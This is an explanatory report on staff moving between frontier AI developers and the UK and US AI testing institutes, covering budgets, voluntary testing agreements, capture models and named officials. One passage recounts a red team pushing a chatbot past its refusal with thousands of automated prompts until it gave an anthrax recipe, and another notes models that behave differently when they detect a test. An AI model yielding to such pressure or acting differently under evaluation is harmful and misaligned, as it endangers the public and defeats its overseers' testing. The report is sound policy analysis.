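# The revolving door between frontier AI developers and government AI testing institutes

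## What the testing institutes do and what counts as a revolving door

A revolving door is the movement of people, in either direction, between a public body and the firms it oversees. The phrase is most familiar from banking and defence, where officials take jobs at companies they used to supervise or buy from, and managers from those companies move into government. Since 2023 it has also applied to a small, new part of government, the institutes that several countries have set up to test the most capable general-purpose AI models. These are the large trained programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Policy specialists call the few companies that build them, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, frontier developers. Governments want to know what the models could help a criminal or a hostile state to do. Much of the expertise needed to test for this is found at the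 developers, so people move between them and the institutes.

The two oldest institutes are the AI Security Institute in London (the UK institute) and a center in the US Commerce Department (the US center). The US center has been renamed twice.

### Origins, names and budgets

In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce. It renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and later turned it into the AI Safety Institute, as Araujo, Fort and Guest recount in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (New York Times, 2026) traces the institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them saying that the pace of development surprised even them. He announced the institute that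 November at a summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 the government changed "Safety" in the name to "Security".

For most of its history, the institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which no longer exists. In July 2026 the government divided the department's functions among other ministries, and the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The Cabinet Office now also leads the effort to get the civil service to use more AI.

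The Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute in the same month as the British one. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, and became industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI, according to NIST (2025). Its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), dates from autumn 2026 and probably follows from an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", which the White House announced in a *Fact Sheet* (2026) on 29 September. NIST was using the new name by late November, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

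The center's place in government is less settled than that of its British counterpart. The head of NIST is also the center's acting director, but two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to write the center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Until such a law exists, a Commerce Secretary can remake the center by announcement, as Lutnick did.

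Britain spends far more on its institute than the United States does. The New York Times put the UK institute's staff at roughly 100 and its government backing at £360 million. That sum covers several years, as the AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year. It also reports more than 100 technical staff, not counting policy and operations. The US center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget according to ABC News. It had the same budget in 2024/25, when Araujo and colleagues counted around a dozen staff. In a body of that size, one or two departures to a developer can end a whole line of work.

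### Testing by agreement

The New York Times watched one British test in May 2026. Four experts asked a chatbot how to make anthrax, and it refused to answer. They then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The experts were acting as a red team, a group that plays the attacker to find weaknesses. Other tests measure what a model can do without safeguards. In one, models from Anthropic and OpenAI worked through a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. The institute also studies whether models can sway people's political opinions, and whether they behave differently when they detect a test.

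After a test, the institute gives its results to the developer, which decides what to fix. Neither institute can order a repair or forbid a release. Araujo and colleagues listed a lack of regulatory powers among the defining features of the British, American and Japanese institutes, in contrast to the European Union's AI Office, which regulates the market. The US car-safety agency, which ABC News used as a comparison, also works differently. It crash-tests cars, shares the data with the public and sets national standards.

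Access therefore depends on agreements with developers. The US center announced its first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. NIST wrote in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the agreements allow tests before and after release, work in classified settings, and feedback from experts across government. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced safeguards or none so that evaluators can see the models' underlying abilities. By May 2026, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST describes the aim as "voluntary product improvements".

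A developer can also decline to take part in testing. In late June 2026, the White House was still urging Meta to submit its models, as Hale reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026).

That month President Trump had added a second American channel, for models with strong hacking abilities, through Executive Order 14409. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets a classified threshold and decides which models cross it. The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access before they release the model to chosen "trusted partners", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). This channel is also voluntary. In the order Trump disclaimed any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements for AI models, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive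 Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026). In August the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing, but it had not released the text when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September.

The UK institute likewise gets models before release. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April 2026 because it feared what the model could do to computer networks, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it. The extent of the institute's access is less clear. It advertises "privileged access" to companies' "development approaches", but the New York Times reported that its researchers get no information about how the top models are trained. Both accounts may be true of different companies or at different times, but in either case the developer chooses what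 to show.

### Four kinds of movement

The clearest case is a move from developer to institute, as when a safety researcher resigns from OpenAI and joins the UK institute as a tester. The worry is that the researcher will keep friendships at the company, unsold shares, and views formed there about which risks are serious.

A tester moves from institute to developer, for example, when someone who has spent two years attacking Anthropic's models takes a job at Anthropic. The worry is that the tester may already have been thinking of the next employer while still at the institute. Some staff at the UK institute told The New York Times that they see their time there as a government "tour of duty". Such a tour is temporary, and the developers are an obvious place to go next.

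A secondment is a temporary posting in which a person works for one organization while still employed by another. For example, an engineer on Google DeepMind's payroll might spend nine months at the US center and then return to the company, so the engineer's future employer is known from the start.

Finally, a person can hold both roles at once. For example, a professor might sit on an institute's advisory board and consult for a developer one day a week. Holding two public posts does not count, because neither is with a developer. Until September 2026 one official was both the UK institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, as the Cabinet Office noted in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). That arrangement raises questions about independence from ministers. Owning shares in a developer does not count either, because it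 is not a job, though it creates a similar conflict of interest.

The four differ in how easily outsiders can see them. Arrivals tend to appear in announcements and staff biographies. Departures are harder to trace because people below the top rank can leave without a public announcement, and a part-time consultancy may not appear in any public record. Any count of moves is therefore likely to overrepresent arrivals of senior people.

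### Capture, and softness in a body that only tests

Regulatory capture occurs when a public body's decisions consistently favour the interests of the firms it oversees, compared with the decisions it would otherwise have made. One lenient decision isn't enough to show capture, because it can be a mistake. Nor is a mild report on a model a sign of capture if the model is in fact harmless. The testing institutes don't regulate anyone, but the term can still apply to them because they make decisions that firms care about, and the firms' interests can influence those decisions.

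Stringency, or how demanding an overseer is, is fairly easy to observe in a bank supervisor. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, can fine a bank and restrict its business. If it becomes lenient, fines shrink or stop, and a researcher can count them and compare banks. A testing institute imposes nothing that a researcher could count. Its stringency depends on what it tests, how hard it tries, what it concludes and what it publishes, and it can ease off on any of these without breaking a rule.

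In the anthrax session, the chatbot refused when the experts simply asked. Had they chosen an easier test and stopped there, they could have truthfully reported a refusal. The amount of effort also affects the result. The UK institute's red team needed about six hours to break the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot, so a team that gave up after four would have found that they held. Wording matters too, because a report can lead with the recipe the model produced or with the thousands of prompts it took to get it, and both versions are accurate. So does timing. The institute's findings on Mythos came out six days after Anthropic announced the model, when security experts could still use them, but half a year later they would have been out of date.

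An institute can also publish nothing. The UK institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, and the US center had stopped publishing its evaluations by August 2026. Secrecy does not prove that an institute is lenient, since a public report should not include working instructions for a weapon, but it does make leniency hard to detect. Without a report, outsiders cannot tell whether the institute found something dangerous, found something embarrassing, or never ran the test.

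Because the institutes cannot punish developers, a developer also has less to gain from winning one over. A bank that wins over its supervisor may avoid a large fine. A developer that wins over a tester avoids some bad publicity and a difficult conversation with the security services, but it could have released the model anyway. However, a developer can decline to share its next model, which gives it leverage over the institute that a bank does not have over its supervisor. An institute that wants to see that model has a reason to be polite even if none of its staff ever worked for a developer or ever will.

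Some critics quoted by ABC News fear that closer ties to the White House could also lead to findings that are muted in deference to the industry. A soft report alone would therefore not prove that the revolving door was the cause.

### Two claims and the evidence for each

Araujo and colleagues summed up one criticism of the early institutes in 2024: their relationship with industry was "productively close but might affect their impartiality". That criticism concerns the relationship as a whole. Two narrower claims concern the revolving door itself: that the institutes cannot work without people from AI developers, and that such people make the institutes more lenient towards developers. Both could be true, in which case the question is how much leniency to accept in return for the expertise, and whether conflict-of-interest rules can reduce that leniency.

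Whether the institutes need to hire people from AI labs depends mainly on skills. The most important evidence is what former lab employees found that others would have missed, though staff records, pay and recruitment are also relevant. The institutes' own testimony counts for less, because an organisation that has hired many people from industry will naturally say that it had to. Some evidence counts against the strict claim that only people from labs can do the work. The leader of the UK red team joined the institute after Harvard, turning down the option of a tech job in San Francisco. The Federation of American Scientists argued that federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which do not rely on developers' money, already have the staff to assess the NSA's standards for frontier models. These two examples do not settle the question, and people who never worked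 at a developer may learn the skills from colleagues who did.

Whether people from AI labs make the institutes more lenient is harder to establish, because it requires knowing what the same institute would have done with other staff. Economic models can show in which direction the prospect of an industry job should influence an official, but not how strongly. Career records allow a more direct test, because researchers can compare officials who later joined industry with colleagues who stayed. Studies of staff flows, share prices and contracts look for signs of favours across whole agencies or markets. Interviews and surveys can reveal how a shared background influences people who expect no reward, which those numbers miss.

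Almost all of the quantitative evidence on revolving doors comes from banking, defence and other fields with decades of records. The AI institutes are three years old, employ few people and keep much of their work private. Findings from the older fields may not apply to them, because many officials in those fields could fine a firm, refuse it a permit or award it a contract, and the AI testers can't.

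## Economic models of how job prospects affect an official's strictness

An official who hopes to work for a company can attract its interest by being lenient, or by finding its faults so skilfully that its managers want to hire them. Economists have modelled both possibilities since the 1990s, mostly with banks, utilities and credit-rating agencies in mind. None of the models below deals with AI testing, so whether their predictions apply there depends on whether their assumptions hold.

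### Jobs as a reward for leniency or for skill

The favour effect is the improvement in an official's job prospects from being lenient. In its simplest form, described by Brezis and Weiss (1997), a company that cannot safely pay a bribe can offer the official a later job at a higher wage than other employers would pay, which is "an implicit bribe". The company will try this if lax regulation is worth more to it than the cost of winning the official over.

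Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, explained why a government might still let its regulators take industry jobs. In the model, a regulator works for the government and oversees a firm that he or she may later join. The main assumption is that the skills that make someone useful to the firm also make that person a better regulator. Che predicted that a regulator who wants an industry job will work to qualify for it and so do the present job better. The regulator may also become more aggressive to show the firm how good he or she is. This skill-signal effect works against the favour effect.

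Che also argued that a government can gain from tolerating some collusion. An official who hopes to sell silence to the firm must first find faults, so the prospect of a deal is a reason to look harder. Deals sometimes fall through, and the government then gets the evidence. In an invented example, an official with no hope of a deal finds and reports 30 faults, while one who hopes for deals finds 60, sells silence on 24 and reports the other 36. The government is better off, but only because more than half of the deals failed. If the firm had bought silence on 40 of the 60 faults, the government would have heard of only 20.

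### Repeated dealings can build trust or buy silence

In Che's model the regulator and firm meet only once, but in Salant's *Behind the Revolving Door* (1995), the regulators and managers of a public utility deal with each other repeatedly. A power company has to spend money on a plant years before it earns the money back, and once the plant is built, the regulator can hold prices down. The managers will invest only if they expect fair treatment later. This trust tends to break down if everyone knows when the dealings will end, because neither side has anything to lose by cheating on the last day, and so neither has much reason to behave well the day before.

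In Salant's model, the effect of the revolving door depends on when people leave. If managers and regulators serve fixed terms that end together, the firm has minimal incentive to invest. Staggered terms and a revolving door can improve the firm's performance if each side responds to what the other did before. A regulator who may later work in the industry still has a stake in it after leaving office. Salant's prediction is about investment, and a regulator who keeps prices high enough to encourage it may look lenient to customers.

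A developer that lends an institute an unreleased model is in a similar position to the power company, since it cannot take back what the testers have learned. Testers who may want to work in the industry have a reason to guard its secrets, so the developer may share more with them.

Repeated dealings can support a corrupt understanding as well as an honest one. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) models a firm that lasts indefinitely, a policymaker who decides whether it may sell each new product, and a series of experts who each inspect one product and then leave. An expert who finds that a product is unsafe can sometimes hide the evidence, but is worse off for doing so unless the firm rewards it. The firm cannot offer that reward in a contract, and an expert has no reason to trust a private promise, but everyone can see whom the firm hires. If it gives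 good jobs to experts who reported no danger, the next expert can expect the same reward without being told. If it fails to do so even once, later experts stop hiding evidence, so the firm has a reason to keep rewarding them.

The most that the firm can credibly offer above the expert's normal wage depends on what it stands to lose if later experts turn honest. De Chiara and Schwarz derived it as

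largest credible premium = δq(1 − η)B / (1 − δqη)

where B is the firm's profit from selling the product (they call it G), q is the chance that the product is unsafe, and η is the chance that the evidence is impossible to hide. The remaining term, δ, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the firm cares about the next round compared with this one. It is high when the firm is patient or deals with the agency often. For a diagram, the authors set q at 0.5, η at 0.8 and B at 20, with a cost of hiding evidence of 0.5. If δ is 0.9, the largest premium is about 2.8, far more than the expert needs. Capture becomes impossible only when δ falls below about 0.23.

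Bribes do not work in this model, because later experts cannot see whether the firm paid. The firm can also always defend a job offer by saying it hired the expert for skill. That may be true, because the firm pays the premium after every favourable report, including those on products that really are safe. A well-paid job after a favourable report therefore does not prove that the expert did the firm a favour. The paper's preferred remedy is to ban industry jobs only for experts who reported no danger, which removes the reward for silence and still lets others take their skills to industry.

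### Accuracy and talent when staff may leave

Like a credit-rating agency, a testing institute assesses a product without the power to forbid it. *Credit Ratings Accuracy and Analyst Incentives* (Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, 2011) models an agency, its analysts, and a bank that may hire them. The agency uses incentive pay to make its analysts work harder. The model assumes that the agency gets no benefit from an analyst's skill once the analyst has left.

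Ratings in the model become more accurate when the agency monitors its analysts more closely and when banks are more profitable. More profitable banks offer more valuable jobs, and analysts in this model win those jobs by being good at analysis. As analysts become more likely to leave, accuracy can first rise and then fall, or first fall and then rise. This is probably because an analyst who expects to leave gains more from skills that a bank values, while the agency has less reason to pay for skills it will soon lose.

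This prediction is about accuracy, not strictness. An analyst who gives a poor rating to a sound bond shows no skill, and neither does a tester who raises a false alarm.

*The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators* (Bond and Glode, 2014) models who becomes a regulator. Banks and regulatory agencies compete for workers of high and low skill. Bankers sometimes get a chance to cheat, and regulators, none of whom are lenient, try to catch them. The key assumption is that working as a regulator brings a benefit besides pay, such as a sense of public service or useful training, and that this benefit is worth more than a banker can expect to gain by cheating.

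The model predicts, surprisingly, that the more enjoyable job ends up with the less skilled workers. In the paper's example, a skilled worker succeeds two times in three and an unskilled worker one time in three. A bank pays them in proportion, 200 and 100. Both would accept 50 less to be regulators, so an agency can hire them for 150 and 50. The skilled worker costs the agency three times as much but is only twice as productive. An agency with 150 to spend therefore gets more done by hiring three unskilled workers than one skilled worker, and it hires skilled workers only when no unskilled ones are left.

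When banking booms, the agencies lose staff, starting with their best, and cheating increases. A bigger budget lets the agencies hire more people but does not close the skill gap. In a version of the model with two career stages, young regulators learn on the job, and those who become highly skilled move to banks. They enter regulation partly because they hope to make that move, so Bond and Glode warned that blocking it would make young regulators more expensive to hire.

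How far this applies to AI depends on whether several average testers can replace one very good one. Bond and Glode acknowledged that their results require some such substitution. Three people can read three times as many bank statements as one, but three average red-teamers may not find an attack that one gifted red-teamer would. If they can't, an institute has to pay for the gifted one or do without.

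### A simple condition for when leniency pays

The favour effect and the skill-signal effect can be set against each other in one line. Take a tester who is deciding whether to go easy on a developer. Let G be the extra pay from a job there over the whole time the tester expects to stay. Leniency raises the chance of getting the job by f, the favour effect. It also lowers the chance by s, the skill-signal effect, because the tester gives up an opportunity to show expertise. The expected gain is therefore (f − s) × G. If c is the expected cost of being caught, leniency pays when

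(f − s) × G > c

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the developer pays £455,000 a year more than the institute and the tester expects to stay there for four years, so G is £1.82 million. If f is 0.02 and s is 0.05, leniency lowers the chance of a job by three percentage points. That lowers the tester's expected earnings by £54,600, before counting any risk of being caught, so a selfish tester would be strict. If f is 0.05 and s is 0.02, leniency raises expected earnings by £54,600 before counting that risk.

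The expected cost of leniency, c, is the chance of being caught multiplied by the resulting loss. With a 5% chance and a loss of £600,000 in pay and reputation, c is £30,000, which is still less than the gain from leniency in the second case. If the tester expected to stay at the developer for only one year, that gain would fall to £13,650, too little to justify the risk.

A larger pay gap strengthens the incentive but does not change its direction. If s is greater than f, a bigger salary at the developer makes the tester stricter, in line with Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's result on profitable banks. The direction also does not depend on the tester's overall chance of getting the job. A tester who is almost certain of an offer whatever the report says has no career reason to slant it.

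The condition simplifies the original models. Bond and Glode noted that in Che's model and in Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's, a worker's conduct can change how much switching sectors is worth but not the chance of switching. The arithmetic is much the same, because the official cares about the chance of moving multiplied by the pay. There is some evidence that officials think about outside jobs well before they leave. According to ProMarket's *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023), US payroll records show many federal employees keeping their salaries just below the level that triggers limits on later work.

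### Shares in a former employer

A recruit who arrives from a developer and keeps its shares has an incentive even without any plan to go back. If the holding is worth H, and a lenient report keeps the share price higher by a fraction h than a strict one would, leniency is worth h × H to the recruit. The full condition becomes

(f − s) × G + h × H > c

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the recruit holds £1 million in shares and that a harsh report would lower their price by 2%. Leniency then saves £20,000. If the recruit also hopes to return to the developer, with f at 0.02 and s at 0.05, leniency loses £54,600 in job prospects. The net loss is £34,600, so the incentive to show skill outweighs the incentives to be lenient. With £3 million in shares, leniency saves £60,000, for a net gain of £5,400 before counting c.

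Showing skill does not raise the value of a tester's shares, so a tester who does not want to return has no career motive to offset the shares' incentive to be lenient. The assumption of 2% is generous, though, because one report from an institute that cannot stop a release may hardly move a large company's share price. Holding shares in a rival of the developer under test can also make a tester too strict.

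Pay in shares also matters when the job still lies ahead. Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *A Regulator's Career Option*, compared the prospect of such a job to a call option, which gives its holder the right to buy something at a fixed price without having to. The official can take the job if the company does well and stay in government if it does not. If an official's public pay over some years is £400,000 and a company would offer shares worth exactly that, the option is worth nothing. Suppose the company then takes a gamble that will leave the shares worth either £800,000 or nothing, with equal chances. Their average value is still £400,000, but the option is now worth £200,000, because the official would gain £400,000 in the good case and lose nothing in the bad one.

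An official in this position benefits from letting the company take risks, even risks that do not raise its average value. Charles-Cadogan presented this as a possible mechanism, and the calibration does not estimate a real effect. The mechanism also requires that the official's decision change what the company does. That is plausible for a bank's borrowing but less so for an AI developer's model release, which can go ahead whatever the official decides.

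### Who applies and what recruits already know

Who applies to an institute can also affect its strictness, even when nobody on its staff is seeking a job elsewhere. Bond and Glode suggested that people who have grown rich in industry may end their careers in public service, because the lower salary matters less to them. Such recruits have little reason to please a future employer, but their wealth may be in shares of their previous one. Others may leave a developer because they think it takes too many risks, and they would probably make an institute stricter. A rule that changed officials' later job prospects would change who applied as well as how those who joined behaved.

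If career records showed that officials who later joined industry had been stricter than their colleagues, there would be two possible explanations. The officials may have been showing off their skill, as in Che's model. Or industry may hire the most able people, as in Bond and Glode's model, and those people may have found more faults even if they weren't thinking about their next job.

Recruits also bring knowledge. *Going Into Government* (Hübert, Rezaee and Colner, 2021) presents a model in which hiring insiders can reduce an industry's influence. It introduces the model with the case of healthcare.gov, the US government's health-insurance website. When the site opened in October 2013, only 1% of the 3.7 million people who tried to register in the first week succeeded. President Obama asked his chief technology officer, Todd Park, who came from the technology industry, to fix it.

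In one model, a policymaker and an interest group want different policies, but both want the final policy to be well made. Making a policy well takes effort and the group has the experts, so it offers the policymaker a well-made policy that favors the group's position. A policymaker without experts has to choose between that and a poor policy of its own. If one of the group's experts moves into government, the policymaker can make a better policy alone, so the group has to offer one closer to what the policymaker wants. The expert shares the group's views and gets no extra pay for moving, but often still wants to move if it would improve the government's work enough.

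People who once worked for a developer can enable an institute to design its own tests instead of relying on developers' tests. But Hübert and colleagues assumed that the insider cannot change what the policymaker wants, and they made no claim about how often that holds in practice. At a testing institute, former developer staff may well help decide which risks deserve attention. If so, they might reduce the institute's dependence on developers while bringing it closer to the developers' view of the risks.

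### Which assumptions fit AI testing

The institutes deal with very few potential employers. The US center has agreements with five developers, and its staff can expect to test the same companies' models repeatedly. Such repeated contact strengthens the mechanism De Chiara and Schwarz describe. In an institute of a hundred people or fewer, everyone is likely to hear where a former colleague went and on what terms.

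Having several possible employers can also protect a strict tester's job prospects, if they all learn about the tester's work. Suppose leniency raises the chance of a job at the developer under test by 0.02, while strictness raises it by 0.01 at each developer that learns of the work. If four developers learn of it, including the one under test, strictness adds 0.04 in total, and with G at £1.82 million a lenient tester is £36,400 worse off on average than a strict one. If the results stay private between the institute and the developer under test, strictness adds only 0.01, and the lenient tester is £18,200 better off. Publishing the results can therefore turn an incentive to be lenient into an incentive to be strict, even if nobody outside checks the findings. These numbers are also invented, and the calculation assumes that the small chances can simply be added.

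These calculations matter more when the pay gap is large. If the actual gap, covered in the discussion of recruitment, is close to the hypothetical £455,000 a year, a change of one or two percentage points in an official's chance of a job is worth tens of thousands of pounds over several years.

Outsiders would also find it difficult to catch a lenient tester. A red team that gave up early could truthfully report that a model's safeguards had held, so c would be close to zero. But the developer may not notice the favour either, because it cannot tell from a mild report whether the team was lenient or the model was safe. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, the tester still has an incentive to be lenient, since the firm rewards all favourable reports alike.

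Skill, however, is easy for a developer to see, because the institute gives it the test results and a working attack on its own model is clear evidence of the tester's ability. A developer that wants to fix its model before release also has good reason to hire the person who broke it. For this part of the work, s is probably larger than f, and the hope of a job should make testers try harder.

That argument does not extend to the institute's public statements. A developer may welcome a private report of a serious flaw but be much less pleased to see it in a headline. A tester who wanted a job would do best to test the model as hard as possible and then describe the results gently. The condition has to be applied to each decision separately, because the skill-signal effect is likely to dominate in testing and the favour effect in wording and publication. An institute could therefore do excellent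 technical work and still publish reports that understate the flaws it finds.

The institutes' lack of power also affects whether capture is possible. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, a bad report keeps the product off the market, so the firm gains all of B from silence. A frontier developer gains much less because it can release its AI model anyway. If B falls from 20 to 2 and the other values stay the same, the largest credible premium at a δ of 0.9 falls from 2.8 to about 0.28. That is less than the 0.5 that hiding evidence costs the expert, and the premium would remain too small however patient the firm was. But if stopping a test early costs the tester only 0.1, capture is possible again. Testing by agreement therefore makes leniency less valuable to a developer but also less costly to a tester, and we can't tell which effect matters more without real values for B and the cost.

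### Motives outside the models

Officials may be lenient or strict for reasons unrelated to their next job. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, modelled public-spirited officials who want to avoid criticism, so they make decisions that keep interest groups quiet and mistakes hidden. Leaver's data from US utility commissions fitted this explanation better than capture. At a testing institute, a developer that complains loudly about a harsh report could make staff more lenient, even those who would never work for it. A public outcry over a missed danger would make them stricter.

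The condition above also covers only one person's career. It omits the institute's interest in keeping its access to models, and a ban on later industry jobs would not change that interest.

The career models also don't explain how people come to believe that a risk is serious or that a company is trustworthy. A tester who spent five years at a developer may sincerely share its judgement and expect nothing in return. Interviews and surveys can detect this kind of influence better than the models can. A sense of duty is easier to include because it increases c, what a tester loses by being lenient, just as a greater risk of being caught does. For a tester who would feel ashamed to slant a report, c could be larger than any salary difference. The models can't show how many testers would feel this way.

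## Who has moved between AI developers and the UK institute

Two people from frontier developers have held the UK institute's top technical posts. Jade Leung came from OpenAI and was chief technology officer until the end of September 2026. Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind and was chief scientist. The best-documented move to a developer is Matt Clifford's. Clifford, an investor who helped set up the institute's forerunner and later sat on its advisory board, joined Anthropic in September 2026. Hardly any moves by less senior staff are on public record.

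| Person | Earlier career | Role at the institute | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | Chief technology officer until September 2026 | Vice-chair; security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce |
| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI, then Google DeepMind | Research director from April 2024, then chief scientist | Founding a nonprofit; adviser to the institute |
| Ian Hogarth | Technology investor, early backer of Anthropic | Co-founder and chair | Chair (as of June 2026) |
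| Adam Beaumont | GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | Interim director until August 2026 | Back at GCHQ |
| Henry de Zoete | Entrepreneur and government adviser | Director from August 2026 | Director |
| Nate Burnikell | Civil service | Chief strategy officer from August 2026 | Joint leader with de Zoete |
| Matt Clifford | Venture investor | Advisory board from November 2023 | Managing director at Anthropic |

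### Two technical leaders from developers

Leung led the governance team at OpenAI before she entered government, according to the AI Security Institute. She helped establish the institute and became its chief technology officer. In August 2025 she also became AI adviser to Keir Starmer, then prime minister. The government announced in *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025) that she would report directly to Starmer and the technology secretary and divide her time between Downing Street and the institute.

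Part of the adviser's job was to help Britain profit from AI. When Leung left that job, the AI minister credited her with establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government speeds up the building of data centres. So for about a year she helped ministers promote the industry while leading the technical work of a body that looks for faults in developers' models. Those two roles would have been in tension even if she had never worked at OpenAI.

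The Cabinet Office said Leung left both posts at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances. She became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, a unit that Ollie Ilott leads in the new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). She also took a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution at Stanford University. None of these jobs is with a developer. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still looking for an AI adviser on 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026).

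Irving led teams at OpenAI and then DeepMind that worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their makers intend. He left DeepMind in December 2023 to join the institute but did not start until April 2024, as he recalled in *Reflections on AISI* (2026). He spent the time in between on family travel and some mathematics, so the gap was a private choice, not a cooling-off period.

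In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving wrote that he moved partly because he thought safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself and too few senior researchers worked close to policy. He was also uneasy that safety work at a developer speeds up AI progress as well as making AI safer. This is one person's account of his own motives, but it is consistent with some recruits leaving developers because they worry about risk. He later wrote that he had arrived with "AI lab blinders on", so he may also have brought some of the developers' assumptions.

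One of Irving's first tasks was to help word the Seoul Commitments, voluntary safety promises that AI companies, including Google, made in May 2024. Google is the parent company of DeepMind, where Irving had led a team until about half a year before. He says the aim was to get the technical details right. Someone who has run a team at a developer is well placed to do that, and to notice a promise so vague that a company could keep it without changing anything, but would also know which wording the company would find easiest to accept. Outsiders cannot tell what difference Irving made without seeing the successive drafts.

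In May 2026 he announced that he would leave the institute, return to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and found a nonprofit for alignment research. He would remain an adviser to the institute, which now calls him its former chief scientist. Founding a nonprofit is not a return to industry, though the nonprofit could come to depend on a developer for money or access to models.

Neither the institute's biographies nor the government's announcements mention whether Leung or Irving held shares in a former employer. This is a significant gap because developers commonly pay senior staff partly in equity. An outsider can see that both had ties to the companies whose models the institute tests, but not whether they still had a financial interest in those companies when they joined.

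### Hogarth's sale and Clifford's conditions

The New York Times reported that Hogarth invested in Anthropic early on and, to avoid a conflict of interest, sold his stake after joining the institute. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023. By May 2026, investors were discussing a value of $900 billion, 225 times as much, though later share issues would have diluted an early stake. Hogarth called selling "expensive" but right.

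The sale removed his direct financial interest in Anthropic's success. Because selling was costly, it is better evidence of good faith than a promise to be impartial would have been. But he sold after joining, so for a time he helped lead the body while owning part of a company in its field. The New York Times gave neither the date nor the size of the sale, so it is hard to say how long that overlap lasted or how much it mattered.

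The government published much more detail about Clifford's investments when he became the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities in January 2025. In *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology listed dozens of companies and set fifteen conditions. During the appointment, he could make no new investments in AI companies, and he needed written permission from the department's top official to change the size of his existing holdings. He had to recuse himself from public procurement decisions. For ten weeks after the appointment, he had to stay out of investment decisions at Entrepreneur First, the venture capital company he ran, and could not advise the AI companies it had invested in.

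He also agreed to try to sell his stake in Faculty, a British AI company, for no more than it was worth when he signed the terms. Without such a limit, an adviser whose policy work raised a company's value could profit from the increase when he sold. By February 2025 he had sold the whole stake. None of the companies he listed as direct investments was a frontier developer.

These conditions came with the post of prime minister's adviser. The department wrote in the same document that it did not expect his role at the institute to conflict with that post, and no comparable terms for the institute's own leaders have been found. None of the fifteen conditions covered a later job at an AI company, although the general rules on jobs after government may have applied to him. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) concerns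 how people enter the institute. The Commission published a separate review of the rules for leaving government in November 2026.

### Leaders from outside the developers

Beaumont was chief AI officer at GCHQ before he became the institute's interim director, and he returned there in August 2026. His path resembles a secondment from another part of government. An official who expects to return to GCHQ has no career reason to please OpenAI. But he might be more willing than an academic to keep findings secret, which would make the institute's public reports less informative even without any influence from industry.

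De Zoete, his successor, founded Look After My Bills, a start-up that went through the Silicon Valley programme Y Combinator in 2018. He advised the government on AI for years and played a key part in creating the institute, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*. Burnikell, appointed at the same time, had worked in government departments for about a decade. At the end of November 2026, de Zoete and Burnikell signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as the institute's directors.

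In June, the Civil Service's job advertisement *Director AISI* had described a different arrangement, in which the director would share the leadership equally with a chief research officer. The director would handle policy, national security and operations, and the research officer would choose the technical priorities. In *Chief Research Officer*, the Civil Service asked for a substantial body of research on frontier AI and enough standing to deal directly with the leading laboratories. Many people who meet that description work or have worked for developers. No appointment to the post appears to be public, so the institute may yet have another senior leader from a developer.

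For now, the institute's two directors come from government and business outside frontier AI. Its biography of its leaders credits Irving and Chris Summerfield, a research director, with having "collectively" led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Irving alone accounts for both companies, so the biography doesn't show whether Summerfield also has a developer's background.

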